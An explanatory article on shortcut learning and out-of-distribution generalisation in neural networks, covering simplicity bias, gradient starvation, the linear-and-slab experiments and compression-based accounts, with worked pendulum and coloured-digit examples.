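# Shortcut learning and out-of-distribution failure when training data cover a narrow regime

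## What a narrow range of training data leaves undetermined

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model gives right answers for a reason that stops holding when conditions change. An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass that appears in most photographs of them, and then miss a cow on a beach. Tests on photographs from the same source as the training set would not reveal the problem. Shortcut learning is part of the wider problem of out-of-distribution generalisation, which is how a model handles inputs unlike those it learned from. Neural networks are very prone to this problem because they have a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which let them fit the same examples in many different ways.

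### Training and testing on the same distribution

Training starts from examples, each an input x paired with a correct output y. A loss function turns every wrong prediction into a number, for instance the square of the difference between the predicted and the true value. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the average of that number over the n examples as small as it can:

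average loss = (1/n) × the sum of loss(f(x), y) over all n examples

Empirical risk minimisation trains a model to minimise its average loss on the training examples. A mistake on one example in a thousand adds only a thousandth as much to this average as the same mistake on every example would. Because the average covers only the training examples, mistakes on other inputs do not affect it.

Training examples come from some distribution, and the training support is the set of inputs to which that distribution gives non-zero probability. Probability can be very uneven within the support. The rare, extreme part of the distribution is its tail, which is heavy if extremes turn up much more often than under a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A regime is a region of input space in which one approximation or set of conditions holds, such as small swings of a pendulum. It matters whether the training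 data stop at the edge of a regime or have a thin tail that reaches into the next one.

Engineers usually hold back a random part of the data and score the model on it. A random split guarantees that the test examples follow the same distribution as the training examples, so this is an in-distribution test (also called "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). An out-of-distribution (OOD) test draws its inputs from a different distribution. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) note that, by definition, a loss estimated on in-distribution data does not determine OOD performance. They trained several networks on the same questions about photographs, with a penalty that pushed the networks to respond to different changes in the input. Three of the resulting models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying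 on different parts of the picture. They conclude that, without further assumptions, an in-distribution score is not a reliable guide to which of several models will do best on OOD data.

Training can also produce such models without a special penalty. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters. The trained models had equivalent held-out scores but behaved differently when tested under other conditions. The researchers found this pattern in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

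When more than one function fits the training data, something other than the data must determine which one training produces. This is called inductive bias, and the architecture, loss function and optimisation method all contribute to it. One example is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to learn simple functions of the input even when more complex ones fit as well or better.

### What counts as a shortcut

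*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such failures, including the cow on the beach, under one definition. A shortcut is a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but does not carry over to harder test conditions, such as those of the real world. Rules that fit the training data but fail an in-distribution test are overfitted. Among the rules that pass that test, shortcuts are those that fail out of distribution, where the intended rule still works.

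Their toy example trains a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two perfectly: the shape of the object, its location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A plain network of three fully connected layers learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing once the objects moved. *Shortcuts*, a popular account in The Gradient by three of the same authors, concludes that location and shape are both valid solutions, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer either. The training pictures do fit both rules, but the conclusion is a little too strong because a network's design can favor one of them. The fully connected network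 learned location, whereas the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image, would have prevented it from taking that shortcut.

A more formal definition, from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, builds the preference in. Give every rule f a description length |f|, the number of bits it takes to write the rule down in some fixed language. Let f* be the intended rule and X the set of training inputs. A shortcut is then a rule r for which

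r(x) = f*(x) for every x in X, and |r| < |f*|.

If a rule r is strictly shorter than f* and agrees with it on X, a learner that returns the shortest rule consistent with its data will never return f*. Length is defined for the function itself, so r and f* must be different functions, and they must differ somewhere outside X.

Suppose the task is to accept strings of 0s followed by an equal number of 1s, and the training set contains every string of up to four binary digits. Only two of those strings qualify, 01 and 0011. A rule that lists those two makes no training errors and can be shorter to write than a rule that counts and compares, but it rejects every longer string it should accept.

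Classical learning theory does not rule this out, because its guarantees cover only average error over the training distribution. Yang and colleagues restate the standard result for the shortest consistent rule: with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of an error on a fresh input from the training distribution is at most (|f| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, where |f| is the rule's length in bits and n is the number of training examples. A rule of 100 bits that fits 10,000 examples therefore has, with 99% confidence, an error rate below 0.74%. Inputs outside the support do not affect this bound. If a tail makes up 0.1% of the distribution, the rule could be wrong on every tail input and still satisfy the bound, because those errors would add only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate.

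The two definitions differ slightly. Geirhos and colleagues require only that a shortcut succeed in one setting and fail in another, whether or not it is simple. The formal definition explains why a learner would adopt the shortcut, but it requires exact agreement on the training inputs, which noisy measurements seldom allow. Its notion of "shorter" also depends on the description language. For example, location was evidently a short description for the fully connected network but would not have been one for the convolutional network.

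*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a third definition, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. D'Amour and colleagues discuss an example that qualifies, a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may record judgments based on things the photograph does not show. If so, the best possible predictor on the training distribution has to use the ink, and a learner that minimises the training loss better will only use it more reliably. The stars and moons do not qualify, because shape alone determines the category and location adds no information. The broader sense, in which a shortcut is a rule that agrees with the intended one on the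 training distribution and fails when conditions change, is more useful for comparing cases.

### A pendulum measured mostly at small swings

The period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing over and back, is a useful example because the right answer is known. A pendulum of length L follows the equation θ″ + (g/L) sin θ = 0, where θ is its angle from the vertical, θ″ is its angular acceleration and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles, sin θ is nearly θ, so the period is close to T₀ = 2π√(L/g) whatever the amplitude, which is the largest angle of the swing.

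To see what larger swings do, keep one more term of the sine, θ − θ³/6. Trinity College, Cambridge, which publishes a short derivation for its clock, then tries a solution of the form θ = a sin ωt, with a the amplitude in radians and ω the frequency. The cube of a sine contains three quarters of the original sine, so the squared frequency falls by a factor of about 1 − a²/8, and the period becomes

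T ≈ T₀(1 + a²/16).

Lima and Arun report in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum* that Bernoulli found this formula in 1749. They also give the exact result, T = (2T₀/π) K(sin(a/2)), where K is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind, a standard integral with no elementary form. For a few amplitudes, the formula and the exact result compare as follows.

| Amplitude | Exact increase over T₀ | Increase by a²/16 |
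|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 30° | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 60° | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| 90° | 18.0% | 15.4% |
| 135° | 52.8% | 34.7% |

Now suppose that someone records swings of one pendulum with a measurement noise of 1%. Nearly all the swings stay below 10 degrees, and one in 1,000 starts from 90. A model that ignores amplitude altogether and always answers T₀ is wrong by at most 0.19% on the small swings, far below the noise, and by 18% on the large ones. Its root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, is

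√(0.01² + 0.001 × 0.18²) ≈ 0.0115,

or 1.15%, where a perfect model would score 1.00%. An engineer who did not already know the noise to be exactly 1% would have little reason to find 1.15% suspicious. In a sample of 1,000 swings, moreover, the chance of no large swing at all is 0.999 to the power 1,000, which is 37%. A separate test set of the same size has the same 37% chance of containing none, so about one time in seven both sets lack them, and the model that ignores amplitude looks perfect.

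### Four ways to lose a variable

The same pendulum can go wrong for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Training data sometimes lack the information needed to determine a variable's effect. If an experimenter releases a pendulum from 8 degrees every time, amplitude never varies, and no analysis of the records can reveal its effect. The same problem arises if amplitude varies only in step with something else. If longer pendulums are always released from wider angles, length could account for the whole change in period. A variable can also vary freely but have an effect too small for the instrument to detect. Lima and Arun put the error of T₀ below 0.1%, about what a stopwatch achieves, for amplitudes under 7 degrees. A more precise clock would reveal the effect, since Trinity College, Cambridge, estimates that an amplitude of 0.05 radians, roughly 3 degrees, already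 changes a clock's rate by some 13 seconds a day. D'Amour and colleagues describe the general situation as a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference meaning that some combinations of conditions never occur in the data. A better learner cannot supply the missing information, which has to come from other data, with different amplitudes or a better clock, or from prior knowledge, such as the equation of motion.

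When one swing in 1,000 is large, the distribution contains the information, but it accounts for only a small share of the loss. The size of that share depends on the loss function. Ignoring amplitude raises the average squared error by about a third, but the average absolute error by only about 2%. A better learner can compensate, for example by giving the rare swings more weight, provided the sample contains any. Reweighting cannot help with the 37% of samples that contain none, because the information is absent. More data of the same kind can supply it, since with 5,000 swings the chance of missing the large ones altogether falls below 1%.

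Small swings alone also contain weak evidence of the dependence on amplitude. If their amplitudes are spread evenly between 0 and 10 degrees, about 1,200 swings are enough to detect it at two standard errors, despite the 1% noise. So whether the information is effectively absent or just accounts for a small share of the loss depends partly on the amount of data.

A simpler feature can displace a relevant one only when both predict the target in the training data. Suppose half the pendulum swings are small and half start near 90 degrees, and the experimenter uses a blue bob for the small swings and a red bob for the large ones. Amplitude now matters a great deal to the loss, but colour predicts the period just as well, so a network that learns colour first has almost no remaining error from which to learn amplitude. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argue that cross-entropy, the usual loss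 for classification, encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that training favours a shortcut in one stylised case. The true rule is exclusive-or, where the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, but the data also contain a simpler, linear feature that correlates with the answer. When a two-layer network is trained on such data with stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, the linear feature competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it. The linear feature inevitably dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible. How far this carries over to large networks is unclear. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) calls the mechanisms behind shortcuts poorly understood, though its measurements on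 vision networks suggest that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature and deep layers mostly lose the intended one.

A better learner can help with displacement, but only up to a point. It can keep both features instead of one, as the networks of Teney and colleagues did collectively. If a few large swings have a blue bob, the data contain evidence that amplitude, not colour, governs the period, and a learner that gives those swings enough weight can use it. But if colour and amplitude always vary together, no learner can work out from the records which of them governs the period, because that information is absent, as it is in the stars and moons example.

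These causes also combine. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that when some classes in an image collection have few examples, the scarcity itself can make a model rely on shortcuts for those classes, as seen in maps of the image regions that drive its predictions. Such classes contribute little to the loss, which makes it easier for shortcuts to displace other features.

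The last cause is wrong continuation, in which the network uses the right variable but extends the relationship incorrectly beyond the training data. A network trained on noiseless small swings might recover the formula 1 + a²/16 exactly. Its predictions would then be correct to a tiny fraction of a percent throughout the training range. At 90 degrees, however, it would predict an increase of 15.4% where the truth is 18.0%, and at 135 degrees it would be far off. Near 180 degrees, where the pendulum almost balances upside down, the true period grows without limit while the formula reaches an increase of only 62%. Even this is a favorable case, because many other curves fit the small swings equally well within the noise and extrapolate worse. The training loss contains no term that would distinguish among these curves, so doing so again requires other data or prior knowledge.

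An experiment on a damped pendulum suggests that prior knowledge can help where training data are missing. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) removed all starting angles beyond 135 degrees from the training data, then constrained how the network's average prediction may depend on the starting angle. Constraints imposed only at in-distribution points did little to improve its predictions. Constraints on an evenly spaced grid of angles gave better predictions than unconstrained training for starting angles outside the training range.

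Prior knowledge often enters through the design of the learner, where it can be mistaken for a better learning method. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of the same six-layer network to evaluate arithmetic expressions. One read the full record of the calculation, and the other, the recursive version, read only the current subproblem. In six experiments, they planted a signal elsewhere in the record that agreed with the right answer throughout training. The full-record version scored at least 99.7% in distribution every time. When the signal no longer agreed with the answer, its accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and between 70% and 99% of its answers matched the signal. The recursive version's accuracy stayed between 86% and 99.7%. It did better because its designers knew that the answer to a subproblem does not depend on the text around it and hid that text, not because it had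 a better way of choosing among rules. The designer of a convolutional network similarly makes location hard to use.

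## When two features both fit: the linear-and-slab experiments

The pendulum's coloured bobs illustrate displacement, but in a real dataset nobody knows all the features or how hard each one is to learn. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data for which they knew both. The networks they trained relied only on the simplest feature, even when the others predicted the answer better.

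### One easy coordinate among 49 hard ones

Each input in Shah and colleagues' main dataset is a list of 50 numbers to be classified as positive or negative. Any one of the 50 coordinates is enough for 100% accuracy. The first is a linear coordinate, which lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so one threshold at zero separates the classes. The other 49 are slab coordinates. Along each of these, the two classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to make the best possible use of it.

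To find out which coordinates a trained network relies on, the experimenters randomise some of them. In every test example, they replace the chosen coordinate with its value from another example picked at random. The coordinate keeps its usual range and frequencies but loses its connection with the class. Accuracy falls to 50% if the network relied on that coordinate alone, and does not change if the network ignored it. The test works on any network because it uses only the outputs, but the experimenters have to know what the features are and how to swap them.

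The networks relied almost entirely on the linear coordinate. Shah and colleagues scored fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks by AUC, a measure of how well the outputs separate positive from negative examples, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Randomising the linear coordinate reduced the AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51, while randomising all 49 slab coordinates left it at 1.00. The outputs also barely changed when the slab coordinates were randomised, so the networks stayed just as confident when those coordinates contradicted the linear one, and a monitor that detects drops in confidence would miss such inputs. The result was the same on a dataset with one linear and 249 slab coordinates, and on a dataset with no linear coordinate, where the networks relied on the single five-band coordinate rather than the seven-band ones.

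Without the linear coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. The data therefore contained enough information to learn the slabs, and the networks were able to use it. When the linear coordinate was present, the networks must have failed to learn the slabs because they learned that coordinate instead.

The result was the same with images. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these combined images. Randomising the photographs left the AUC at 1.00, but randomising the digits lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.53. Yet one of the four networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

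In all these datasets the easy feature is perfectly reliable, as location was for the stars and moons, so it is reasonable for a network to use it. In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear coordinate so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, and combined it with 49 seven-band slab coordinates that each predicted 100%. About 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples then contradicted the linear rule, but any one of the slab coordinates would have classified them correctly. The researchers tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network and kept the best. Test accuracy was still only 94% to 95%, and it fell to 50% when they randomised the linear coordinate. Training accuracy was over 98%, so the networks had memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the slabs. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the bias lowered accuracy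 even on test data from the training distribution.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several separately trained networks, are commonly used to improve accuracy, but they help only if the networks make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate even noisier, so that it predicted 75% of the labels. Each network scored 75%, and so did ensembles of three, five and ten, because all the networks relied on the linear coordinate and misclassified the same inputs. On data that contained only five-band coordinates, different networks relied on different coordinates, and an ensemble of ten improved accuracy by about 20%.

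Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, did no better at making networks use complex features. The data for this experiment had ten five-band coordinates with narrow gaps between the bands and ten seven-band coordinates with wider gaps. A classifier that used all 20 could withstand alterations of size 0.62, and one that used only the five-band coordinates could withstand 0.30. Networks trained against alterations of up to 0.25 became fully robust to them, but did so by combining only five-band coordinates. At 0.30 and above, where the networks would also have needed the seven-band coordinates, training failed and accuracy stayed at 50%.

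The paper draws the same conclusion for the joined pictures, but the evidence there is less clear. Adversarial training raised accuracy on altered pictures from about zero to 98% or more, and the text attributes all of it to the digits. But the accompanying table lists accuracies of about 50% with the photographs randomised, which would mean the networks relied on the photographs, though the column is probably mislabelled.

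### Why the slab weight stays small

Shah and colleagues also prove that the bias occurs in a smaller version of the problem. The first coordinate equals the label y, which is +1 or −1. The second is a slab coordinate with three bands: it is 0 for negative examples, and +1 or −1 with equal probability for positive ones. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of k units,

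f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + vₖ max(0, wₖ·x),

with output weights v fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k, so that training adjusts only the vectors w. The function max(0, ·) is the ReLU, the usual activation function. The quantity y f(x) is the margin, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The theorem uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which falls steadily until the margin reaches 1 and is zero from there on.

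With high probability, the network classifies nearly every new example correctly after a fixed number of training steps. Each unit's weight on the linear coordinate then has magnitude close to 2/√k. Its weight on the slab coordinate is close to its random starting value and at most on the order of 1/(√(dk) log d), at least about √d times smaller than the linear weight.

The proof also shows why the network relies on the linear coordinate. Each example changes the weights in the direction that increases its own margin. On the linear coordinate, these changes all have the same sign, so each step adds the same amount to the weight. On the slab coordinate, half of the positive examples have the value +1 and half have −1, so their effects cancel unless a unit responds more to one half than the other. As the linear weight grows, units with positive output weights start to respond to all positive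 examples alike, so the effects cancel more exactly. Units with negative output weights start to respond only to negative examples, whose slab coordinate is zero. Almost no loss remains by the time the linear coordinate has brought the margins close to 1.

### Gradient starvation

With two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. The loss never reaches zero, but its slope becomes very small as m grows. Each example's contribution to the gradient, which helps determine the direction and size of the next weight update, contains the factor sigmoid(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m).

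| Margin m | Factor sigmoid(−m) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |

An example with a margin of 5 therefore affects the weights about 75 times less than it did at the start of training, whichever feature produced the margin. Once an easy feature has raised the margins, the examples contribute very little to learning any other feature they contain.

A linear classifier with two features can show the effect. Suppose one feature equals the label and the other equals eight times the label. The margin is then m = 8u + w, where u is the weight on the large feature and w is the weight on the small one. If both weights start at zero, u grows eight times as fast as w, so the large feature contributes 64 times as much to the margin. When the margin reaches 5, w is only 0.08. If the classifier had trained for the same time on the small feature alone, w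 would have reached about 0.9. If the large feature later reverses its sign, the classifier will get every answer wrong, even though the small feature is still correct.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a general treatment. The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which found that features present in most examples slow the learning of features present in few. Pezeshki and colleagues study very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their parameters. They break the training data down into features, each with a strength s, and write z* for the response to a feature at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

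dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

which means that making the first feature stronger weakens the final response to the second. They prove that this happens in two-class problems with the logistic loss when feature 1 is the stronger one and the two features overlap slightly in the examples.

The experiments also show that a small change in the data can make a network rely on only the simpler feature. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

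If large margins are the problem, a penalty on large outputs should help. Pezeshki and colleagues add the squared output to the loss, which they call spectral decoupling, and test it on coloured digits. Colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. The shape of the digit can predict at most 75% of the labels in either setting, because the experimenters made a quarter of the labels wrong. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test, and training with the penalty scored 68.4%, not far below the 73.0% of a network that saw only grey digits. The network trained with the penalty had still learned colour. When tested on colours without digits, both networks scored 9.4%, but the ordinary one was so much more confident that colour overrode shape in its predictions. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty with access to the test environment,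 which someone facing an unknown shortcut would not have.

Starvation explains only part of the results in the slab experiments. In the theorem of Shah and colleagues, every example contributes at full strength until its margin reaches 1, yet the slab weight stays small because of the cancellation. Starvation also does not explain why one feature gets ahead initially.

### What makes a feature easy

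Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, answer that question for two-layer networks that start from very small weights. At first every margin is close to zero, every example has a factor of about 0.5, and the hidden units develop independently. A unit pointing in direction v then grows exponentially, at a rate given by the size of

G(v) = (1/n) × the sum of ½ yᵢ max(0, v·xᵢ) over all n examples.

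Without noise, G in the three-band problem above is 0.25 along the linear coordinate and 0.125 along the slab coordinate. In the time a unit pointing along the linear coordinate grows from 0.001 to 1, a unit that kept pointing along the slab coordinate would reach only about 0.03 from the same starting size. On this account, a feature is easy if a single hidden unit can already match it to the labels.

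The winning directions depend on the data, not the number of units, so a wider network does not learn a richer set of features. Most earlier proofs applied only to data that a straight boundary can separate. Tsoy and Konstantinov extend the result to an exclusive-or pattern, which no straight boundary can separate. In a simulation with 4,096 hidden units, nearly all the units ended up pointing in one of four directions. The proof that this persists to the end of training relies on an assumption about a four-unit network, which Tsoy and Konstantinov checked by simulation.

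They also trained a network on joined pictures from all ten classes and then tried to recover the photograph's class from the network's last layer. At best they recovered it 45% of the time, against about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone. Chance is 10%, so the last layer retained some information about the photographs. A network can therefore hold information about a feature even when its output doesn't depend on that feature.

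Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias without a list of features. Their test combines two inputs, keeping the part of the first that lies along a few chosen directions and taking the rest from the second. If the output stays what it was for the first input, the network depends only on those directions. The definition also requires that a second network reach high accuracy when trained only on the part of the inputs outside those directions, which shows that the first network ignored something useful. Morwani and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on real photographs, including Waterbirds, a collection that places land and water birds against land and water backgrounds. They also used this definition to build ensembles in which each new network trains on inputs without the directions that earlier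 ones used. These ensembles were much more robust to random noise than ordinary ones.

Their theorem allows any number of complex features. If the features are independent within each class and a straight boundary on one of them separates the classes with a wide enough gap, training converges to a network that uses only that feature. The theorem applies to infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and a particular scale of starting weights, and it assumes that training converges.

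Two equally simple features can differ in availability, which is how easily a network can extract them. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate this from predictivity, which is how often a feature gives the right label. They raise a feature's availability by increasing its scale or lower it by applying nonlinear transformations, then compare the network's reliance on each feature with that of the best possible classifier. Networks relied more on a sufficiently available feature even when it was less predictive. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, an image network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. In Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks rely more on the bird.

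Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule for two-layer ReLU networks. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class average from zero in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so the network favors the less reliable feature once its scale is about 24% larger. The derivation rests on several approximations, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact threshold. It is also hard to separate a from μ in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained networks and found that it rose with the correlation between shortcut and label.

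### Optimiser or architecture

Shah and colleagues attribute the bias to stochastic gradient descent and its variants. They point out that networks can represent better solutions that training does not find. In one experiment, they took a network that had already learned seven-band coordinates, added a linear coordinate to the data and continued training. The network began to use the linear coordinate but did not entirely stop using the slabs. The result therefore depends on the path that training takes as well as on which solutions fit. The choice among common optimisers made no difference. The AUC after randomising the simplest coordinate was between 0.495 and 0.502 with SGD, Adam and RMSProp.

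The evidence that architecture contributes to the bias comes mainly from Hermann and colleagues. Keeping the data and starting weights the same, they replaced the nonlinear activation function with a linear one, and most of the bias disappeared. Adding layers increased the bias. Shah and colleagues had compared four activation functions and found no difference, but all four were nonlinear. The comparison with linear networks is also limited, because a linear network cannot use a slab coordinate. It can show a preference only between linear features, which is a milder form of the problem.

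The two explanations seem compatible, given the theorem of Morwani and colleagues. It builds on an earlier result that training of this kind, if it converges, finds the network whose smallest margin is the largest possible for a given total size of weights. The optimiser and the loss produce this effect, but the architecture determines how much weight each function needs, and in a ReLU network a slab needs more than a straight boundary. Pezeshki and colleagues note that training maximises the margin in the space of hidden units, which can be large when the distance in the input space is small. A network can therefore have a large margin without using every feature, although Shah and colleagues expected a large-margin classifier to use them all, because that puts the boundary as far as possible from the data. The bias therefore has more than one cause, and changing the loss, the architecture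 or the starting weights can weaken it.

### When the bias helps

Simplicity bias first attracted attention as a reason neural networks work so well. Large networks can memorise random labels, yet on real data they usually learn rules that hold for new examples. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation contributes to this. If training and test data come from the same distribution, the strongest features predict well in both, and a network that never learns the weaker ones cannot overfit to them.

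In their experiment on hair colour in celebrity photographs, only 0.85% of the training pictures show blond men. A version of their penalty, with settings tuned separately for each class, raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40% to 83% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. Someone who expects the same mix of pictures in deployment might reasonably prefer ordinary training. Even then, the bias can reduce accuracy, as it did with the noisy linear coordinate, where it lowered those networks' accuracy on ordinary test data by five percentage points.

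Whether the simplicity bias helps seems to depend on the task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) searches for the best activation function for each task instead of assuming the ReLU. For image classification, the search found functions very close to the ReLU. For tabular data, regression, some algorithmic problems and cases of shortcut learning, it found functions that favour more complex solutions and perform better. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that training with higher learning rates makes networks less dependent on shortcuts and easier to compress. A compressible network is simple in one sense, so a network may be able to keep some of the benefits of simplicity without relying on the easiest feature.

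## How many rare examples it takes to break a shortcut

In many datasets a shortcut is right on most examples and wrong on a few, but a network may not learn from these exceptions. When Shah and colleagues made their shortcut, a linear coordinate, wrong on about 2,000 of 40,000 examples, the networks kept using it and memorised most of the exceptions. The number of exceptions needed to break a shortcut depends on how hard the intended rule is to learn and how reliable that rule is.

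### Bits for the rule and bits for the data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a rule p, which gives each possible label a probability, and then the information needed to correct its predictions. The total cost is

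total bits = L(p) + the sum of −log₂ p(y|x) over all N examples,

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule. The sender pays L(p) only once, but the second part grows in proportion to N. The cheapest rule may therefore be a short, inaccurate one for a small dataset and a longer, more accurate one for a large dataset.

Suppose the true rule makes no errors but takes 2,000 bits more to describe than a shortcut that is right 99% of the time. The shortcut should give its answer a probability of 0.99. Encoding a label then takes −log₂ 0.99 = 0.0145 bits when the shortcut is right and −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits when it is wrong, which averages 0.0808 bits per example. The true rule needs none of these bits, so its total description becomes shorter than the shortcut's after about 2,000/0.0808, or 24,800, examples.

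| Shortcut is right | Bits saved per example | Examples needed | Exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.286 | 7,000 | 350 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 24,800 | 250 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 175,000 | 175 |
| 100% | 0 | never pays off | none |

Breaking a shortcut takes fewer exceptions when they are rarer, because each one takes more bits to encode under a rule that is almost always right. But the dataset has to be much larger to contain them. If the shortcut is always right, the true rule saves no bits, so no amount of data favors it over the shortcut. The formal definition of Yang and colleagues covers only this case.

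Marty and colleagues measure the length of a rule by training the network on a few examples, measuring its loss on the next few, adding those to the training set and repeating. The length, L(p), is roughly the sum of these losses minus the final network's loss on the same examples. A rule is therefore simple for a given network if the network can learn it from few examples.

### Coloured digits with a watermark

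To test the account, Marty and colleagues trained small fully connected networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, and its colour did so 75% of the time. They trained new networks on datasets of many sizes and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled one feature among the test images. Networks trained on few images relied mainly on colour, and those trained on many relied on shape.

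More data had the opposite effect in another experiment. In it, 15% of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict only 85% of them. The images came from two equally common sources with opposite colour codes, which made colour useless by itself. But each image also had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels, drawn from 50 patterns that belonged to its source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the source, read the colour correctly and predict every label, saving about 0.61 bits per image compared with using shape. Networks relied on shape at intermediate training-set sizes but switched to the watermark when they had enough images to make memorising it worthwhile.

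Like the surgeons' ink marks, the watermark carries information that the intended feature lacks. In such cases, a large enough dataset makes a network less robust, so the network may rely on the intended feature only within a limited range of dataset sizes.

Marty and colleagues also predicted the dataset size at which each switch would happen. They estimated the cost of each rule from networks trained on images in which only one feature was informative. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed sizes were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.976. The theory also predicted OOD accuracy well for whichever feature dominated, although real networks shifted between features gradually rather than all at once.

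This is good evidence for the account, but only for small networks and 32 × 32 images. The estimates require a great many training runs, and the experimenter has to know the competing features and be able to isolate them. The account also doesn't settle what happened in Shah and colleagues' experiment. A slab rule would have saved about 0.286 bits on each of 40,000 examples, a total of about 11,500 bits. Either the rule took more than 11,500 bits for their networks to learn, or the networks were not behaving like ideal compressors.

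### When imbalance helps

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found a task where a less reliable shortcut was harder to break, although one would expect it to be easier. They gave small transformers, the type of network used in language models, sequences of five integers between 0 and 19. The task was to tell whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to answer according to whether the largest integer was odd or even.

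Each training set had 16,384 examples, and the experimenters varied the share on which the shortcut was right. They tested the networks on 2,048 sequences on which the shortcut was always wrong. A run counted as a success if the network got all 2,048 right in at least one test.

| Shortcut is right in training | Successes, one layer and one attention head | Successes, two layers and two heads |
|---|---|---|
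| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The one-layer networks behaved as expected, but the two-layer networks did best when the shortcut was right most often. Chou and Hoang attribute this to shortcut saturation. A network quickly learns a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, and the examples that fit it then contribute little to the gradient. The same effect causes gradient starvation, but here the exceptions still have a large loss and keep pushing the network towards the true rule. A second layer may let the network learn that rule without first losing the shortcut.

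At the end of training on the 90% data, the gradient from the exceptions was 8.8 times as large as the gradient from the other examples in one-layer networks, and 16.8 times as large in two-layer networks. If these are averages per example, the smaller ratio is about what one would expect from a network stuck on the shortcut, because there are nine times as many ordinary examples as exceptions and the two groups' total gradients would cancel at a ratio of nine. The larger ratio might be a result of learning the true rule rather than its cause. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their analysis shows only correlations.

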